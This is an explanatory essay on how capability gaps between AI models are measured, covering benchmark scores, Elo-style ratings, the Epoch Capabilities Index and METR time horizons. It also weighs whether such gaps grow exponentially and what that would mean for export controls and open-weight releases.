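# How Capability Gaps Between AI Systems Are Measured, and Whether They Grow Exponentially

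## What a capability gap is, and the argument about growing gaps

A capability gap is the difference between what one artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and what another can do. The term appears in company announcements, news stories about the United States and China, and debates over who may buy which computer chips. It usually comes with a number, such as how many points ahead, times better, or months behind one system is. These numbers do not all mean the same thing, and some may be meaningless. The problem gets worse when people say a gap is growing exponentially, which means it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time.

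### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers called parameters, or weights. An automatic process called training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well on a huge collection of examples. The models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning they can do many kinds of task, from writing text to writing software.

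A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. In their survey of the research, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that more training compute still produces better models. They add that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

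A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One might consist of 500 programming problems, with the percentage of correct solutions as the score. No benchmark covers everything, and models are uneven. Bengio and colleagues use the word "jagged" for systems that excel at hard tasks but struggle with simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. A claim that one model beats another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

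The frontier model is the most capable model available at a given date on a given measure, so the frontier model for mathematics may not be the frontier model for coding. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a model, from the user's side, as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text.

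An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can also modify it and continue training it on their own examples, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) includes in its definition. Many people use the looser label "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, avoid it for most such releases because the developers do not share the training data or the training pipeline. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

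### Score gap, ratio gap and time lag

Alder and Birch are two invented companies that each released a new model on three dates. One test scores all six models on a common scale.

| Release date | Alder's model | Birch's model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 40 | 30 |
| January 2026 | 60 | 40 |
| October 2026 | 75 | 60 |

The score gap is the difference between the two scores at the same date, which is 20 points in January 2026. The ratio gap is the leader's value divided by the follower's, which is 60/40, or 1.5, on that date. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach a level after the leader has reached it. Here it is six months, because Alder had a model at 40 in July 2025 and the follower reached 40 in January 2026.

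By October, the score gap has fallen to 15 points and the ratio gap to 1.25, but the time lag has grown from six months to nine. The lag grew because Birch took nine months to climb from 40 to 60, which Alder had done in six. The score gap shrank because Alder gained only 15 points in those nine months, while Birch gained 20. Whether the gap grew in 2026 therefore depends on the measure.

The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two versions of the time lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. For Alder and Birch in January 2026, the backward-looking lag is six months and the forward-looking lag is nine months, but nobody could have known the forward-looking figure in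 January. This is why published lags are usually backward-looking.

Real releases also don't line up as neatly as those in the table. Suppose Birch's January model had scored 45, which no Alder model ever scored. One can compare it with Alder's closest lower-scoring model, which gives a lag of six months, or its closest higher-scoring model, which gives no lag. One can also fit smooth curves to both companies' scores over time and measure the distance between the curves. Scaling01 prefers the curves because they treat both companies alike and show whether the lag is changing, but concedes that they also smooth over any sudden break in the trend.

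### Which statements a scale permits

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to determine whether human sensation can be measured. Its members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, where they argued over a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement and that each supports only certain statements.

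An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the winner beat the runner-up but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences always mean the same amount, but the zero is set by convention. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, something at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as something at 30. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank.

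Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent. Lengths can be multiplied by a constant, as when converting inches to centimetres. Celsius temperatures can be multiplied by a constant and then shifted, as when converting them to Fahrenheit. Ordinal numbers can be changed in any way that keeps them in order.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a rule that a numerical statement is meaningful only if every change the scale permits leaves it true, or every such change leaves it false. In their example, yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius, so it depends on the choice of scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. With maxima of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on successive days, the first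 rise is 0.95 times the second, whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

If Alder's and Birch's scores are only ordinal, the rule allows us to square them all. January's 60 and 40 become 3,600 and 1,600, and October's 75 and 60 become 5,625 and 3,600. The gap shrank from 20 to 15 on the original scale, but it grows from 2,000 to 2,025 on the squared scale, and neither scale is more correct. The time lag still goes from six months to nine, because equal scores stay equal when squared. An ordinal scale can therefore show that Alder leads and by how many months, but not how much more capable it is.

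Even a lag in months is independent of the choice of scale only where the follower matches a score that the leader actually had. Stevens objected to straight-line interpolation on ordinal data, and his objection also applies to lags read off a line between two releases. For the imagined Birch model at 45, a straight line between Alder's 40 and 60 gives a lag of 4.5 months. Squaring the scores first changes the lag to about 4.7 months, a small difference due entirely to the choice of scale.

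If the scores form an interval scale, "the score gap shrank by a quarter" is a fact about the two companies. The ratio gap is still meaningless, because adding 100 to every score, which an interval scale allows, changes January's ratio from 1.5 to 160/140, or about 1.14. We can say that Alder's model was one and a half times as capable as Birch's only if the scores form a ratio scale.

The kind of scale that a claim of exponential growth needs depends on what is said to grow. "The score gap doubles every year" compares one difference with another, so it needs only an interval scale, because subtracting one score from the other removes the arbitrary zero. "The leader's capability doubles every year" needs a true zero too, as does any claim about the ratio gap. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore asks for an interval scale at least and a ratio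 scale if possible. It also warns against treating the number of right answers on a test as a ratio scale for capability. The number itself is on a ratio scale, but a pupil who gets six out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

Some statisticians reject the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore the old criticisms of it and decades of later work in data analysis. Suppes and Zinnes allowed for a middle ground, scales that are only approximately interval, and showed how one might arise when we know only which differences are larger than which. If the first of three items is at 1 on a line and the second is at 1.5, and we know only that the next step is larger, the third item can be anywhere above 2. With twenty or more items, and no steps wildly out of proportion, such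 comparisons narrow each item's possible positions far more. So a scale of AI capability need not be perfect for talk about the size of a gap to make sense, but somebody must be able to tell which of two improvements was bigger.

### Who is ahead of whom

People use these measures to compare several kinds of pairs. The narrowest comparison is between one laboratory (a company that develops leading models) and its nearest rival. Another is between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the lag between these two among its highlights, as something that changes the risks. A third comparison is between countries, nearly always the United States and China, because, as scaling01 notes, they have most of the research, computing power and best models.

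The comparisons overlap. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed, so the same difference in scores can be read as a gap between countries or between open and closed models. A country's frontier is the best model from any of its laboratories, so the United States could stay ahead of China for years even if the lead kept changing among American companies and none was ever far ahead of the others.

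A laboratory may also release a model weeks or months after it is ready, and outsiders can test only the models they can access. A comparison of public models can therefore miss part of the leader's advantage, or miss that the follower also has an unreleased model.

### The argument

Fears that one developer will pull far ahead of the others draw on an argument that goes roughly as follows. This version is a reconstruction and is not taken from any particular author.

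1. There is a scale of capability on which the size of a difference has meaning.
2. On that scale the leader's lead grows exponentially.
3. A large enough lead lets the leader restrict what others can learn.

If all three hold, and nothing interrupts the growth, the leader will sooner or later be able to restrict what others can learn.

Two existing measures could serve as the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI infers from results on many benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. But the argument must use the same scale throughout. If a measure is chosen because leads on it grow exponentially, the argument would still require evidence that a large lead on that measure brings power over other people's knowledge. For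 example, a company could be far ahead at programming and still have no special means of stopping people from reading textbooks.

Any lead that grows without limit will eventually pass any threshold, even if it grows by the same amount each year. Exponential growth changes how soon this happens. A lead of 10 points that gains 10 points a year takes 99 years to reach 1,000, while one that doubles every year passes 1,000 in the seventh year. This matters to the argument because the slower growth leaves about a century in which rivals, governments or accidents could prove the forecast wrong.

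A leader could have the power to restrict what rivals learn in two ways. It could withhold its own knowledge, by not releasing models or not publishing methods. It could also interfere with information that others already hold or could find without its help, which is a far stronger power. Either would make the lead grow faster, because rivals who learn less improve more slowly. This effect makes the argument more alarming if the leader already has such power, but it cannot be used to show that the lead will grow large enough to confer that power.

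### What hangs on it

Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. If leads grow exponentially, a small head start now is worth a great deal later, and the case for strict controls is strong. If the follower instead trails by a steady number of months, controls may add some months to the lead, and a government has to ask how it would use the extra time. Chips matter even when two countries have equally good models because, as scaling01 points out, they determine how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast.

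Timing matters for open-weight models because their release is irreversible. If they follow closely behind closed models, a laboratory that withholds a dangerous capability gives others only a short time to prepare defences. If they keep falling further behind, the danger shrinks, but so does one of the benefits that Tse and colleagues claim for openness, that it counters the concentration of AI capability in a few rich firms. Their framework also faces the problem of measuring the gap, because it covers only open-weight models whose risk-relevant capabilities "approach or match the current frontier", and someone has to judge how close a model must be to qualify.

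The third premise matters for concentration of power. Competitors tend to imitate a company with an ordinary commercial lead, and competition authorities can usually watch for a while before they act. If a lead let its owner block imitation, authorities would have to step in while the lead still looked modest. To write a rule for when to intervene, they would need a way to measure when a lead is too large.

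## Benchmark scores, ratings and combined indices as scales of capability

The argument that capability gaps are growing needs a scale on which the size of a difference has meaning. Candidates include the percentage scores developers publish with every major release, the ratings websites derive from head-to-head votes, and the single number Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks.

### Percentage scores

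The gap between two models' benchmark scores depends on the choice of questions, even when the models don't change. Suppose one model answers 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and another answers 40, so the first has 50% more right answers. Suppose also that 30 of the questions are easy and both models get all of them right. If the designers drop those 30, the scores become 30 and 10 out of 70. The better model now has three times as many right answers as the other, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 29. If the designers instead add 100 easy questions that both models get right, the scores become 160 and 140 out of 200. The better model then has only one-seventh more right answers, and the gap shrinks to 10 percentage points.

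Guessing also distorts the ratio between two scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing. Scores of 60% and 40% are 35 and 15 points above that baseline, a ratio of 2.3 rather than 1.5. Some benchmarks also have errors in their answer keys, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak and very weak models score alike. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate strong models. In a table of results from Epoch AI, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini both score 87% on a mock version of an American high-school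 mathematics competition, but 25% and 20% on FrontierMath. The same competition was far too hard for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which scored 1% on it and 92% on a set of primary-school word problems.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the value of a percentage point depends on the task, even on a benchmark that covers the full range from hopeless to perfect. An autopilot that makes the right control input 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would be extraordinary, and going from 1% to 2% would matter less than going from 0% to 1%. Percentage scores usually show which of two models is better at the task tested, but they are poor evidence of how much better it is.

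### Ratings and the odds of winning

Ratings dispense with the fixed list of questions and compare models with each other. The best-known system comes from chess and carries the name of the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating, and if A and B stand for the two ratings, the probability that the first player wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. The formula is easier to grasp in terms of odds, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A little algebra turns it into

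odds of winning = 10^((A − B)/400)

so a player who is 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. A lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

Elo ratings have no true zero, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. But each rating can be converted to a Bradley-Terry strength, which equals 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400. Ratings of 1,600 and 1,200 correspond to strengths of 10,000 and 1,000. A player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined strength, so the first player's chance is 10,000/(10,000 + 1,000). These strengths form a ratio scale. A player with zero strength loses to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against every opponent. Doubling a player's strength adds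 about 120 points to their Elo rating.

The website LMArena rates language models this way, using votes from users who compare two models' answers. The same method works on an ordinary benchmark if we treat each question as a game between the model and the test. A model that scores 60% then has odds of 3 to 2 and one that scores 40% has odds of 2 to 3, so the first is 2.25 times as strong. This ratio is valid, but it differs from the 1.5 we got by counting right answers.

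The ratio compares odds of winning, which depend on how well the judge can detect differences as well as on how large the differences are. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. If an employer can detect differences as small as 1%, Alice gets nearly every job they both apply for, so her odds against Bob are enormous. If the employer can detect only differences of 50% or more, the two win about equally often. Votes on chatbots have the same weakness. When most users ask questions that both models can answer well, votes will split about evenly, and the ratings will be close even if one model is far better at hard problems.

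Odds of winning are a ratio scale of winning, but using them as a ratio scale of capability takes a further argument, which nobody has supplied outside games. The distinction matters little in chess, where being good mostly means winning, except at the extremes. The best chess programs never lose to a human, so their odds against one have no upper limit, but few people would call them infinitely better at the game. They win so reliably partly because they never make the clear mistakes that decide games between people. Similarly, a model that beat another in 99.9% of programming contests would have odds of about 1,000 to 1 but would not be a thousand times as good a programmer.

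### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Educational testers have long used nearly the same formula for exams. In item response theory, a statistical method for analysing test results, each person has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. The simplest version, called the Rasch model, is Elo's formula in different units, with the person and the question in place of the two players.

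The ECI applies this to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, start from the idea that a model's score on a benchmark rises in a roughly straight line as the model gets more capable, except where the benchmark is much too hard and the score sits at 0%, or much too easy and it sits at 100%. Rounding off the corners gives an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, a single number. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. It is large when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small rise in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

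If Alder's model scores 88% and Birch's scores 27% on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula gives Alder's model a capability of 2 and Birch's a capability of −1, since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27. The models are then 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart, because a steeper slope means that a smaller difference in capability produces the same difference in score.

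Suppose Alder's model also scores 50% on a second, harder benchmark with slope 1. That benchmark's difficulty must then be 2. A third company's model has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which is one unit above its difficulty, so its capability is 3. It is 4 units ahead of Birch's model, although the two have no benchmark in common. The index can therefore compare models from years apart, even when no single benchmark was hard enough for the later one and easy enough for the earlier one.

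The example gave the slopes, but in practice the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown and have to be estimated together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method depends on overlap. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard optimisation program to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The fit takes a few seconds.

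People must choose the scale's zero and unit, because the predictions do not depend on either. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

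As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, ratios depend on the choice of scale. GPT-5's capability is 1.46 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale (2.65 against 1.81) and 1.15 times on the public one. Ratios of differences should be the same on both scales, and they roughly are. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 4 times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original paper, and about 4.6 times in Epoch's published table. The mismatch is probably because the two fits used different sets of results.

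### How well it fits, and how fast it is rising

A single number for capability predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores using R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They then repeated the whole fit 100 times on random selections of the benchmarks. The median estimate of the frontier's pace was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

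Developers have a motive to train for the benchmarks they advertise, so the team also compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading laboratories report with capabilities estimated from benchmarks they do not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, equal to about eleven weeks of frontier progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. The average could hide differences between developers. Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune more heavily for benchmarks, in which case the index would understate the gap between open and closed models.

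Within a family of models that share the same training methods and data, the index rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Ho and colleagues estimate that amount at roughly 0.39 units, or a little over eight months of progress at the frontier. Their estimate is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the values for the three families range from about 0.28 to 0.46.

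Ho and colleagues were surprised when their fit suggested that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because many users had found the later step less impressive. They offer two explanations, that people had got used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the data on early models are too sparse to trust. Either may be right, but users may also have been judging something the benchmarks miss, which the index cannot rule out.

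Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before and about 15 after. Lewis suspects that a change in the benchmarks caused some of this acceleration.

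Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

Each score has a margin of error, which matters when measuring gaps. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% range of about 145 to 149, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a range of about 143 to 147. These ranges overlap, so a lead of two or three points may be noise. Published scores can also change, because Epoch re-estimates all scores together when it adds new results. OpenAI's o1 scored about 141 in an earlier table and 142.7 in a later one.

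### The curve behind the intervals

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the ECI is an interval scale of capability and the first premise holds. Lewis replies that the equal intervals come from the S-shaped curve that the researchers chose at the start.

In the worked example, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. That ratio comes from the choice of a logistic function rather than from observation, and a different function would have given a different ratio. Lewis compares this to older intelligence tests, whose designers ranked people by their raw scores and then spread the ranks along a bell curve. Because the designers chose the curve, the fact that IQ follows it is not a discovery about intelligence.

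How much the choice of curve matters depends on which scores are being compared. On the logistic curve, an improvement from 88% to 98% is almost twice as large as one from 27% to 50%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it is less than half as large. Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line, and it fit their data just as closely, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. The fits therefore don't establish which improvement is larger, and a scale must at least do that before anyone can discuss the size of a gap.

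The problem is less severe for the index as a whole, because a model's capability score is based on several benchmarks and the two curves nearly agree for scores in the middle of the range. Lewis calls this part of the problem relatively minor, and points out that replacing every ECI score with the model's rank would leave the overall picture much the same, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. In principle, enough data could show which curve fits better. Chess switched from a bell-curve formula to the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the bell curve predicted. But AI benchmark results near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a test like that.

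His larger complaint is that the fit can shift and stretch each benchmark's curve but must give every curve the same shape. Progress might be very slow above 80% on a benchmark with a cluster of very hard problems at the end, but speed up there on another. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the index becomes only an ordinal scale.

This matters more because benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks. People design them to tell current models apart, and design new ones as models improve. If real progress slowed while each new generation of benchmarks covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores would still rise quickly, and a careless reader would see steady progress. The fit can in principle detect this, because narrower benchmarks have steeper slopes, but only if the common shape it assumes is right. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep,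 on average, as earlier ones. He admits that this proves little by itself, since the newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes and the fit may have accounted for them correctly.

Different slopes also mean that a unit of capability has a different effect on each benchmark. One more unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with slope 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with slope 2. If all slopes were equal, as in the Rasch model, a unit would have the same meaning on every benchmark, just as a 400-point Elo lead means odds of 10 to 1 against any opponent. Somebody could perhaps assemble a set of benchmarks with equal slopes. This would give a sound interval scale for the ability to answer benchmark questions, but how that ability relates to other capabilities would remain an open question.

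### What schools have learned

Education researchers face this problem when they measure how much children learn from year to year. Eight-year-olds and eleven-year-olds take different tests, so the researchers include some of the same questions in the tests for neighbouring years and use them to put all the scores on one scale. They call this vertical scaling.

Briggs shows the method working under ideal conditions in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*. He simulated 1,000 pupils in each of four school years. Every pupil took a 20-question test that shared ten questions with the test for the year above or below, and the answers followed the Rasch model exactly. He set the true gains between years at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 units. Linking the tests one after another gave estimates of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40, and fitting all four years together gave nearly the same results. The method can therefore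 recover the true intervals if the assumed curve is correct.

Nobody knows the true growth curve for real children. Studies of this kind regularly find that pupils gain less each year as they get older, and Briggs asks whether that slowdown is real or comes from the scale. Formulas that let questions differ in slope tend to stretch the ends of the scale, which can exaggerate growth in the early years and compress it later. The growth pattern can also depend on whether the shared questions cover material that pupils should already have mastered or material they are just starting.

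Researchers who study school testing have much better data than anyone has on AI. A bank of school test questions may contain hundreds of items, each answered by thousands of pupils. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI's data, with most models tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. A century of school testing has not established whether twelve-year-olds really learn more slowly than eight-year-olds, so the ECI alone is unlikely to establish that AI progress is speeding up.

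### Reading the index as linear anyway

The best support for treating the index as linear is the regularity of its results. Ho and colleagues fitted it without using models' release dates or the amount of compute that went into them. Even so, the frontier rose roughly linearly over time, apart from the change of pace in 2024, and capability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. A badly distorted scale would be unlikely to produce either result. Scientists have often chosen one scale over another because it gave simpler laws.

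These laws are simple on more than one scale. Suppose we replace each capability C by e^C, just as we can replace an Elo rating by a Bradley-Terry strength. A steady rise over time then becomes exponential growth, and the relation to compute becomes a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies capability by a fixed factor. The predicted benchmark scores are exactly the same, but a constant 10-point lead on the first scale grows exponentially on the second. We therefore cannot tell from orderly trends whether equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability or equal multiplications of it.

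Outside knowledge can narrow the choice of scale a little. People can often tell which of two large improvements is bigger without a formula, and a scale that contradicted most of these judgments would be a bad one. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the power of 250, but he doubts that this helps much, because calculating growth rates requires a scale that is very nearly right. His view seems sound for fine comparisons over long periods, such as whether progress was faster in 2023 or in 2026. The assumptions do less harm when comparing rivals whose models come out around the same time and are scored on much the same benchmarks. Among models of the same year, a 20-point gap on the ECI is almost certainly larger than a 5-point gap, but whether it is four times as large depends on the curve.

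### More than one axis

All this assumes that capability is a single quantity. Ho and colleagues call that assumption false but keep it because it is simple and works fairly well. In their own results, Anthropic's Claude models did better than a single capability score would predict on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of largely the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two patterns explained most of the variation. The first was general capability. He named the second "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

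When capability is measured on two axes, the size of the gap between two models depends on how the axes are weighted. Suppose Alder's model leads Birch's by 8 points in coding and trails it by 4 in vision. If both skills count equally, Alder is 2 points ahead. If vision counts three times as much as coding, Birch is 1 point ahead. The choice of benchmarks builds such weights into a combined index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without adding any information. Adding several hard coding benchmarks would tilt the index towards whichever company was best at coding.

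Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. All three use the general index's scale, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. These indices can show that a company leads in one field and trails in another, but they are noisier than the general index because they use fewer benchmarks, sometimes only two for a given model.

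No single number can rank humans and models correctly on both abstract visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most adults find the puzzles easy but do little better than chance on the science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Lewis thinks that one common scale works for people because human brains are much alike, and another works for language models because they also resemble each other. We call AI abilities uneven because we take our own as the standard. A bat, he suggests, would likewise find human abilities uneven, with impressive eyesight and very poor echolocation.

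The formula extends easily to several skills. Each test-taker gets a separate ability for each skill, each benchmark gets a weight for each skill, and the weighted sum of abilities goes through the same S-shaped curve. Some versions use four skills and include groups of people, from laypersons to experts, among the test-takers. These versions separate fluent puzzle-solving from scientific knowledge and from the ability to carry out long tasks, and the best models can score above experts on one skill and below them on another.

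These versions need far more data than the single index, and more than is available. Most test-takers have results on only a handful of benchmarks, and several quite different sets of axes fit those results equally well. To get a stable answer, analysts have to add assumptions, for example that an expert is at least as good as a layperson at everything, or that new models in a family usually improve on the old ones. These assumptions are reasonable, but the second directly affects how fast models seem to improve. Where the data are thin, an analyst who has assumed steady improvement cannot count it as a finding.

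## Time horizons: capability measured in hours of human work

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

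### How METR times people and tests models

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from tasks as simple as looking up a fact to ones that would take a professional more than a day, and a program checks each answer.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. The professionals start each task without prior knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a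 new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

Each model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α reflects how able the model is, and β is how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve but has to infer each task's difficulty from models' scores, while METR gets it by timing people. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

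Suppose Alder's model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of ten |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 |
| 1 hour | 7 |
| 4 hours | 3 |
| 16 hours | 1 |

The best-fitting curve has α = 5.23 and β = 0.757, so each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 34 minutes, although the test contained no task of either length.

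A model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The values and how fast they double

The first five rows of this table come from estimates METR (2026) published in January. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR employee.

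| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

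In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and later figures put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours.

METR computes the intervals by recalculating each horizon many times on random selections of tasks and runs, so they mainly show how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks. But all the models take the same tasks, and an unusually easy selection would tend to raise all their horizons. The ratio between two models' horizons is therefore probably more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest.

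METR originally found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. With the new suite, METR puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the 196-day rate and 17 at the 89-day rate.

These rates depend partly on the tasks used. The old suite gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. With the new suite, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

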